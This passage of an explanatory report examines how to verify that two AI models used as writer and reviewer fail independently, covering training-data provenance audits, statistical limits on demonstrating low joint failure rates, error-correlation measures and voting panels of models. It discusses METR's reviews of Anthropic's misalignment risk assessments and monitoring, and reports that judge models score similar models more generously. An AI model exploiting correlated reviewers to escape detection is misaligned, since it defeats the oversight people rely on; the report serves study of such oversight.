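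It is harder to find out from the outside whether a model was trained on particular data. The usual approach, called membership inference, checks whether the model predicts a text unusually well. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can't count as proof, because nobody knows how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it. Finding out would require retraining the model without the text.

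Canaries get around this problem. Suppose a data supplier generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in a batch of examples before selling the batch. A model that never trained on the batch has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning that string a higher probability than all the other 999. If two companies' models both pass this test, the auditor has strong evidence that both trained on the same batch. Suppliers could do this routinely at little expense, although a customer who removed odd strings while cleaning the data would defeat it.

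### Why absence is harder to prove

A single canary can show that two models share a source, but to show that they share none, an auditor has to rule out every source that either developer might have used, including ones nobody thought to list.

Negative results help only a little with this. Suppose there are ten sources that two developers each have a 50% chance of sharing, and a test that detects a shared source 80% of the time and never gives a false positive. After one negative result, the chance that the source is shared falls from 50% to about 17%. If all ten tests come back negative, and the sources are independent of each other, there is still an 84% chance that the developers share at least one. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' tests, a tiny p-value is nearly conclusive evidence of shared weights, but a large one might only mean that somebody disguised the shared weights well.

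*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that gives evidence that a model was not trained on a particular dataset. The test relies on the observation that two models agree more closely about which words in a dataset are predictable when neither has trained on it than when one has. It correctly ruled out training on every unused dataset tried, and never did so for a dataset that the model had used. But the auditor needs the dataset, the suspect model's word probabilities and a second model that hasn't seen the data, which would be hard to find for something as widely copied as Wikipedia.

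A verified transcript of the whole training run would show whether any given data was used, because it would include everything the model was trained on. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes replaying a developer's checkpoints to confirm that it used no other data, but notes that replaying all of them means repeating the training. It also acknowledges that developers may refuse to reveal their transcripts for commercial reasons. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to verify that a dataset was not used as an open research question.

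The claim that two models share no source would be false for most pairs of frontier models, since their developers use many of the same web pages. An auditor can more easily test a narrower claim, such as "no firm supplied preference data to both developers between January 2025 and June 2026", because it covers a finite set of contracts and a single invoice could disprove it.

### How far an auditor can rely on the developer

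The developer holds the contracts, staff lists and transcripts, so an outside auditor depends heavily on what the developer chooses to show. Nobody has yet published a provenance audit of two rival frontier models. The closest experience comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments.

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But the internal report contained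 examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That month, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to see information the company can't publish, and gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information. The first results appeared in November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

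The public could check little of this, so better access informed the reviewers much more than their readers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still state that redactions had occurred and describe in a table what kinds of evidence they affected.

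A provenance audit would be difficult because the auditor needs training records from two competing companies. The auditor could examine both sets and publish only the overlaps, such as a shared supplier of coding environments. This would reveal little about either company's methods, but readers would have to trust the auditor's search. The auditor should therefore also report which records they saw, which ones they tested against the models and which ones they accepted on the developers' word.

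Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are already discussing audits when companies still seldom make claims structured enough to verify or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. Claims about a model's provenance are easier to make precise because they concern files, contracts and dates, but companies have had little reason to make them.

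### What a complete audit certifies

In the best case, an audit of the payment-software models from earlier sections would find no sign of common ancestry in the weights, no shared documents in the verified transcripts, and no shared supplier in the contracts. The assessor could then sign a statement that models A and B are separate in their starting weights, data and suppliers. This statement would be much stronger than "the models come from different companies", and would make it very unlikely that the reviewer is the same model as the writer under another name.

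The audit would still establish only how separate the sources of models A and B are. A programming forum and a textbook can teach the same mistake even if they have no documents in common, and the records don't show how many such mistakes A and B share. The assessor therefore can't use the audit alone to put an upper limit on the pair's joint failure rate.

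## How much testing a very low joint failure rate would need

An assessor can put a ceiling on a pair's joint failure rate by giving both models many tasks with known answers and counting the tasks that both get wrong. For the 2% ceiling in the first section's invented certificate, about 150 tasks without a joint failure would be enough. A ceiling of one in a billion would take three billion such tasks.

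### The 3/n bound

Let q be the true joint failure rate, and suppose the assessor draws n tasks at random from the work that the models will do. A task produces no joint failure with probability 1 − q, so all n tasks pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−qn) when q is small. The assessor wants to rule out any value of q that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, those are the values for which qn is greater than 3. With no joint failures in n tasks, therefore:

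joint failure rate ≤ 3/n, with 95% confidence

A joint failure during the test doesn't disprove the claim, but it raises the number of tasks needed.

| Joint failures found | Ceiling with 95% confidence | Tasks needed to show one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
| 12 | 19.4/n | 19.4 million |

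The assessor has to choose a row before starting. If they plan for 3 million tasks, find one joint failure and then extend the test to 4.7 million, a pair whose joint failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

The shortest test, which allows no joint failures, also often rejects good pairs. A pair whose true rate is half the limit would pass it only 22% of the time. The same pair would pass the longest test in the table, which allows up to 12 joint failures, about 82% of the time. For the invented certificate, the longest test needs about 970 tasks instead of 150.

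The bound depends on the number of separate tasks, which may be very small even when a test has many inputs. Ron and colleagues, for example, gave each program a million inputs, but these count as a single task for the model that wrote the program. A test that fills 3,000 templates with different names and amounts has a similar weakness, because a model that misreads a template will probably misread every version of it.

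### Testing each model alone and multiplying

Testing each model separately takes far fewer tasks. If each completes 3,000 tasks without an error, the assessor can put both error rates below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million for the pair, with a thousandth of the testing.

Multiplying the models' failure rates gives their joint failure rate only if they fail independently. By the formula in the first section, an error correlation ρ of just 0.01 adds about ten joint failures per million tasks to the one expected under independence, making the true rate about eleven times the claimed one. The counts in *FinGREAT* implied a correlation of about 0.75 between two frontier models.

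How small would ρ have to be for the shortcut to be roughly right? If both models have error rate p, the joint failure rate is p² + ρp(1−p). It stays within twice the product if ρp(1−p) is no larger than p², which means:

ρ ≤ p/(1−p) ≈ p

For error rates of 1 in 1,000, ρ must therefore be no more than about 0.001. This limit falls as the models improve, to 0.00001 at error rates of 1 in 100,000.

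Confirming that ρ is this small takes as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly, so the shortcut saves no testing. If the models are independent, model B fails on 1 in 1,000 of the tasks that model A gets wrong, and a ρ of 0.001 raises this to 2 in 1,000. By the 3/n bound, the assessor would need 1,500 of A's errors, with B right on every one, to show that B's rate is no higher than that. A errs on one task in 1,000, so collecting 1,500 errors takes 1.5 million tasks. Measuring the joint failure rate directly, with a ceiling of two in a million, takes the same number, or about 3/(2p²).

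Smaller tests leave a wide range of correlations open. This table assumes that each model errs on exactly 1 task in 1,000.

| Tasks without a joint failure | Ceiling on the joint failure rate | Largest ρ still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 |
| 1.5 million | 2 in a million | 0.001 |

A company that has already collected 1,500 of A's errors could give B the tasks where A made them, but the errors would have to be a fair sample. Users report only the errors they notice, and the unnoticed ones may be the ones that a second model would also miss.

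### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail once every ten billion hours on average. Seeing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

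A very low joint failure rate can be calculated from individual failure rates by assuming independence, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million executions. If the programs fail independently, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, the same individual failure rates allow that chance to be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

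A long test without joint failures can be misleading too. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still have a 92% chance of finding no joint failure. The engineers might conclude that the programs were independent, although they fail together about a thousand times more often than independent programs would.

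Experiments can therefore refute independence among fairly unreliable programs, as Knight and Leveson's did, but they can't establish it when joint failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli also consider whether a general formula could predict joint failures from quantities that are easier to measure. They point out that no physical law governs human programming mistakes, so the formula would have to come from experiments. Checking the formula for very reliable systems would take even more testing than checking one such system.

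They allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in use but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing. A system that handles one input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that handles one input a month needs 16 days.

The exception was little use for flight control, but it covers many AI reviewers. Suppose a company approves 10,000 bug fixes a year and will accept one joint failure in ten years. The permitted rate is 1 in 100,000, so the test needs 300,000 fixes, or thirty years of work. Enough copies of the two models running in parallel could review that many in days. Finding out which fixes are wrong is harder. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

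### What the assessor believed beforehand

Could other evidence make up for a short test? Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examine this with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as results arrive. If the assessor begins with almost no idea of the rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is:

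t/(t + s)

If s equals t, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, the assessor can give only even odds that the next thousand will be failure-free. The same reasoning applies to tasks, so after a million tasks without a joint failure, the odds are even that the next million will have none.

An assessor can claim more only by starting with more confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but there is time to test it for only a thousand. They work out what the assessor would have to believe beforehand for a failure-free test to be enough. One such set of beliefs already gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raises that only to 50%.

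A strong opinion could be reasonable if the developer's methods had a good record. But an assessor who starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed in all n attempts should put the probability that the next attempt succeeds at (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same argument to design diversity. Even if earlier projects achieved low dependence between programs, it isn't nearly certain that the next one will. Combining a good record with a test that shows no failures helps, but they don't expect a dramatic improvement.

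Developers also cannot just keep testing and fixing until the rate is low enough. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later repair removes a rarer one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. For a neural network, the usual repair is more training, which creates a new version with different errors, so the earlier test results no longer fully apply.

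Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on software with an extremely low failure rate. British nuclear guidance at the time didn't allow claims that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### Mobileye's billion hours

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, argued that it could validate self-driving cars without billions of miles of road tests by multiplying the error rates of two sensing systems. Its plan, set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), was to build one system that could drive using only cameras and a separate one that could drive using only radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Mobileye reasoned that if each system made a serious sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, the two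 together would do so less than once in about a billion hours (*Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, Ars Technica, 2018).

According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, validation requires tens of thousands of hours of data instead of hundreds of millions. A description of Mobileye's safety methodology says the company calculates the probability that both systems miss a critical object by multiplying their individual probabilities of missing it, which assumes that the misses are independent.

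The result is extremely sensitive to that assumption. If the errors of the two systems had a correlation of 0.01 from hour to hour, both would fail about once in three million hours, which is 300 times as often as Mobileye calculated. Experiments with ordinary software suggest a similar figure. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* reports that adding a second, diverse program reduced failures by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. The same reduction would give Mobileye's systems one joint failure in 300,000 to three million hours.

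Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* roughly estimates that human drivers in the United States go about 50,000 hours between accidents that cause injuries. A car with a comparable record might be a good car, but that record wouldn't support the claim of a billion hours.

Mobileye gave reasons for expecting near independence. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, and stray metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog and rain affect both cameras and lidar, but Mobileye argued that they would produce different errors. A camera might miss a real object, while reflections from droplets might make lidar detect one that isn't there. Bishop found the same advantage in two reactor programs that could only err in opposite directions. The advantage would disappear in any conditions that made both sensors miss the same pedestrian, and we can't tell how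 common those conditions are from a list of plausible differences.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions but doubted that the two systems would fail independently. He said someone would have to demonstrate that independence in practice. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid added that the software that combines the two systems can have its own faults. Testing each system separately would not detect them.

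Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses its sensors differently. According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, the company's Dmitri Dolgov said in 2026 that cameras, lidar and radar are "not backups to each other" and that each adds something the others lack. A car designed this way does not have two complete systems whose error rates one could multiply. Mobileye has since broadened its safety argument. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a long average time between failures is necessary but not sufficient, and that the developer must also eliminate unreasonable risks.

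Carmakers can collect evidence faster with more cars. At 25 miles per hour, 100 cars driving continuously would take about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, confirmed that calculation but asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. At the same speed, 100,000 cars that each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, would take about 14 years. Customers would own most of a fleet that size, so the evidence would arrive after the cars were on sale.

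### Starting from a belief that the assessor can defend

Conservative Bayesian inference is one way to address Littlewood and Strigini's problem. The assessor states only one or two beliefs they can justify and assumes the worst case for everything else. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) applies this approach to two-channel systems.

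In a simple version, the assessor states only a probability θ that two models never fail on the same task. If they can fail together, their joint failure rate is some unknown q. After n tasks without a joint failure, the probability of one on the next task is:

(1−θ)·q·(1−q)ⁿ / (θ + (1−θ)·(1−q)ⁿ)

The assessor then uses the q that makes this probability largest. A very high q would almost certainly have shown up in the test, and a very low one would do little harm, so the worst case is in between. The table gives the number of clean tasks needed to bring the worst-case probability down to one in a million.

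| Initial probability that the models never fail together | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3,700 |
| 90% | 39,000 |
| 50% | 280,000 |
| 1% | 2.6 million |

The method can greatly reduce testing if the assessor has good grounds for optimism, but the evidence gives reason for pessimism about two large language models. The experiments in earlier sections found shared errors between models from different companies, and nobody has shown that any two general-purpose models have none. An assessor who follows this evidence would start near the bottom of the table, where the method saves almost no testing.

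### Stress tests and automatic graders

Another way to shorten the test is to concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause joint failures. Suppose that 1 bug fix in 1,000 involves a repeated payment and that all joint failures occur on those fixes. Testing 3,000 such fixes without a joint failure would put an upper bound on the joint failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for that group and 1 in a million for all fixes.

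The weak point is the assumption that the models never fail together on the other fixes, which would take about three million ordinary tasks to check to the same standard. Mechanical engineers can avoid this much testing because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has no such scale of stress, because failures come from particular combinations of events, and they regard stress testing as mainly an aid to debugging. Language models usually have no such scale either, since a model can solve a difficult problem and still misread a simple one. Stress tests are good for finding joint failures, and so for disproving a low rate, but they can't establish a low rate without strong knowledge of where failures occur.

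A more promising approach is to reduce the human time each test takes. If a person took ten minutes to check a task, three million tasks would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. An automatic grader could remove nearly all of that work, but its two kinds of error have very different consequences.

If the grader wrongly reports a joint failure on one task in 10,000, it will raise 300 false alarms in three million tasks, which a person could check in about 50 hours. If it misses half of the real joint failures, a test that reports none supports a ceiling of 6/n on the joint failure rate. If it misses 90%, the ceiling is 30/n. The worst case is a grader that shares the two models' mistake, because it will miss that mistake every time, however many tasks they attempt. This is a serious risk when the grader is a third language model. Ordinary software tests can also miss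 errors, as the benchmark's own tests did in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

Automatic grading is most convincing where a simple program can check whether an answer is correct without solving the problem, as with a sorted list or a formal proof, and least convincing for reports, advice and open-ended code.

### A second channel that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplication is valid. They were thinking of systems such as Sizewell B's, where a complex computerised system has a much simpler backup. The complex channel, A, will certainly fail sometimes. The simple channel, B, may be what they call "perfect", meaning that it contains no faults that could ever cause a dangerous failure.

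Their proof goes as follows:

1. Both channels can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B. It doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so A's failure on one demand reveals nothing about it, as long as the two probabilities are known.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

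joint failure rate ≤ (A's failure rate) × (probability that B is imperfect)

The third step fails when both channels are complex. A's failure on a particular demand suggests that the demand is hard, which bears on whether B will fail on it too. The covariance between the channels' difficulty functions, which Littlewood and Miller identified, therefore matters again.

In practice, assessors don't know either probability exactly, and one doubt may affect both. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood a safety requirement, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability C that some common fault defeats both channels. The chance of a joint failure is then at most about:

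C + (A's failure rate) × (probability that B is imperfect)

The suggested values are 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failure rate and 1 in 100 for the probability that B is imperfect. Adding C to the product of the other two gives about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. If both channels improved until that product was 1 in 100 million, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000.

An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows what C has to cover. Two engines stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system was designed to ignore its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. The separate monitor didn't help because the mistake was in the rules for deciding which computer to trust.

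Testing can measure A's failure rate, and Littlewood and Rushby consider this feasible down to about 1 in 10,000. The evidence about B comes mainly from formal proof and close inspection. They suggest an assessor could credibly put B's probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but acknowledge that nobody has experience making such estimates. A single dangerous failure by B in testing would invalidate the claim.

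Assessors who prefer confidence limits can use Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident in the figure for A and 90% confident in the figure for B, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident in the product of the two figures.

A large neural network can't be the simple channel. Every general-purpose language model fails on some tasks, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the formula returns A's failure rate unchanged. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may fail but only extremely rarely. That doesn't help either, because showing that a language model fails so rarely would require the huge test that the method is meant to avoid.

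A neural network can still be part of channel A. In the payment software example, the writer and reviewer together could form A, and the conventional program that blocks card numbers from leaving the network could be B. If tests show that the two models let a card number leak in at most 1 fix in 1,000, and the assessor gives the blocker a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby's figures apply. To be perfect in their sense, the blocker would have to recognise card numbers in every form, including encoded or split ones. It would not protect against other failures, such as charging a customer twice.

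### Which rates testing can reach

For two neural networks with no simpler backup, the assessor has to estimate the joint failure rate by counting how often both fail on the same test task. The costs below are illustrative and assume that running both models costs 10 cents a task and that a person needs ten minutes to check each result.

| Ceiling on joint failures | Tasks without a joint failure | Cost of running the models | Checking by hand |
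|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 150 | $15 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $3,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $300,000 | 500,000 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $300 million | 500 million hours |

A determined company checking results by hand could demonstrate a joint failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, the same limit that Littlewood and Rushby give for random testing of conventional systems. With a reliable automatic grader, it could demonstrate 1 in a million for narrow tasks. Demonstrating 1 in a billion is infeasible for almost any real use. Conventional software faces the same limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial electronics, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that it is hard to demonstrate extremely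 high reliability this way.

Many companies would run out of realistic tasks before they ran out of money. A company that approves 10,000 bug fixes a year would take 300 years to reach three million. It would have to generate most of its test tasks artificially and show that the two models fail together on those as often as on real ones.

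## Measuring whether two models make the same errors

Testing cannot measure very rare joint failures, but most pairs of language models fail together often enough to measure. An assessor can use a few thousand tasks with known correct answers to estimate how often two models fail together and how far those failures are from independent.

### The procedure

For the payment-software models from earlier sections, the assessor could proceed as follows:

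1. Draw tasks at random from the company's recent bug fixes, so that each kind of fix is as common in the test as in use. Fixes that neither developer could have trained on are best.
2. Decide how to tell a correct fix from a faulty one before running either model.
3. Run the model versions that the company uses, with the same prompts, tools and amount of reasoning. If the reviewer normally sees the writer's draft, it should see it in the test too. A separate run in which both models solve each task alone shows how many errors they share without influencing each other.
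4. Record whether each model was wrong on each task and what answer it gave.
5. Compare the number of joint failures with the number that two independent models of the same accuracy would produce.
6. Report a confidence interval for each result.

The interval usually comes from the bootstrap. A program draws tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If several tasks come from the same template, the program has to draw whole templates, because those tasks are not separate evidence. If the test found no joint failures, the redrawn sets won't contain any either, so the assessor needs the 3/n bound from the previous section instead.

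Models may answer the same question differently each time, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* has each model answer every question five times and compares all 25 pairings of two models' answers. The study's 38 models form 703 pairs, and an unusual model would affect all 37 pairs that include it, so the bootstrap resamples models rather than pairs.

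### Three measures of shared error

Researchers correct for accuracy in different ways. The φ coefficient is another name for the error correlation ρ. Rearranging the first section's formula, with J for the joint failure rate and p1 and p2 for the error rates, gives:

ρ = (J − p1·p2) / √(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a measure called error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. It starts from the share of tasks on which both are right or both are wrong, and asks how far this exceeds the share expected by chance:

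error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The expected share is (1−p1)(1−p2) + p1·p2. A score of 0 means the two models' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means the models err on exactly the same tasks.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) adapts this formula for multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. In CAPA's simplest form, the observed share is the fraction of questions on which both models choose the same option. With m options, the expected share is (1−p1)(1−p2) + p1·p2/(m−1). The second term is the chance that both models err and, choosing at random, pick the same wrong option.

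Here are three invented pairs of models that each answered 1,000 questions with four options.

| Pair | Errors by each model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | ρ | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 and 200 | 50 | 25 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Q | 100 and 100 | 46 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| R | 100 and 100 | 40 | 40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Each measure ranks a different pair highest. Pair P has the highest ρ because its weaker model is wrong whenever its better model is. Error consistency is lower for P because it counts as disagreements the 150 questions that only the weaker model got wrong. Pair R has the highest CAPA because its models give the same answer whenever both are wrong.

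The right measure depends on how the check works. If a program compares two models' answers, pair R is the most dangerous because 40 errors raise no alarm. If a person relies on at least one of the two models being right, pair P is the worst, and ρ is useful because it fits directly into the formula for the joint failure rate. If an assessor publishes the counts, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

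The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. Suppose one model splits its probability 49% to 51% between two options and another splits it 51% to 49%. The models choose different answers although their probabilities are almost identical, and CAPA takes this similarity into account.

For models that approve or reject work, any single figure can hide whether they share the errors that matter. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) recommends measuring correlation separately on good and bad items. Suppose two pairs of models judge 500 faulty and 500 sound programs, and each model makes 50 errors on each kind. The first pair shares 40 errors on faulty programs and five on sound ones, while the second shares five on faulty programs and 40 on sound ones. Both pairs have an overall ρ of 0.39, but both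 models approve 40 faulty programs in the first pair and only five in the second.

Models seem to grade more generously when they review models that answer exam questions similarly. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them on multiple-choice questions, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be 71% correct and one of Meta's Llama models to be 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The researchers note that they have shown only a correlation.

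### How many tasks a measurement needs

Suppose two models each err on 5% of 1,000 tasks. If their errors are independent, they should fail together on an average of 2.5 tasks. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.05, the expected number is 4.9. The assessor might report dependence only after finding at least six joint failures, which keeps the risk of a false alarm below 5%.

| True ρ | Expected joint failures in 1,000 tasks | Chance of finding at least six |
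|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 4.9 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 98% |

This test would miss a correlation of ρ = 0.05 almost two-thirds of the time, even though that correlation nearly doubles the joint failure rate. A finding of "no significant correlation" on 1,000 tasks is therefore weak evidence of independence. With 4,000 tasks, the expected number of joint failures is 10 if the models are independent and 19.5 if ρ = 0.05, and a threshold of 16 would detect the difference about 80% of the time.

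Stronger correlations are easy to detect but still hard to measure precisely. If the same two models fail together on 22 of the 1,000 tasks, they are clearly not independent. But even if we take their error rates as exactly 5%, ρ could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.65.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that the original formula for the error consistency interval was wrong and that many publications still use it. They instead simulated 100,000 experiments with independent participants to find out how much overlap arises by chance alone.

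### Nine judges and about two votes

Some developers use a panel of models that vote, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. The effective number of models expresses how much of this benefit remains. For k models with an average correlation of ρ̄ between pairs, it is:

effective number = k / (1 + (k−1)·ρ̄)

The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of k independent records has 1/k of the variance of a single record. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (k−1)·ρ̄, so k correlated records are equivalent to a smaller effective number of independent ones. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ̄ but never exceeds it.

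*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Adding more similar models could not raise the number of effective votes above about 2.6.

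The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

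Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same company had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

The estimate of 94% already allows for some items being harder than others. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed and found that it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. But a sentence that is clear to people can confuse models, so difficulty probably explains more than that. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, difficulty common to all the models could explain the whole correlation.

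People appear to be more independent than models on these tasks. Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, equivalent to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. However, he drew ten labels at random from the pool for each item rather than following ten particular people. The comparison also favours people because their majority defines the correct answer. If most people make the same mistake, the dataset records it as correct, whereas a mistake that most models make counts against them.

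The labels are also a problem for the models' results. Kohli deliberately included equal numbers of items with high and low human disagreement, and on a contested item the majority answer may be no better than the alternative. But contested labels can't explain most of the result. The panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 in a test with fixed correct answers.

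The effective number describes the average of the votes, so it doesn't show how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three models each make 100 errors in 1,000 tasks, and every pair shares 20 of them. All three models fail together 20 times if every pair shares the same 20 errors, and never if each pair shares different ones, but the pairwise correlations are identical in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* shows that these correlations determine the joint failure rate for two models but not for three or more. Anyone relying on a larger panel therefore has to count its joint failures directly.

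### Errors in forecasts

Some answers are probabilities, which are not simply right or wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting study described earlier, the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, partly because some events were unpredictable. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of that part. The human forecasters' combined forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If the people's remaining error was all bad luck and the models knew nothing the people didn't, subtracting this bad luck from the models' errors lowers their average correlation from 0.77 to about 0.5. The models therefore probably shared avoidable errors. For example, all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes".

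### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to measure how similar each model was to models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reached a similar conclusion with more models.

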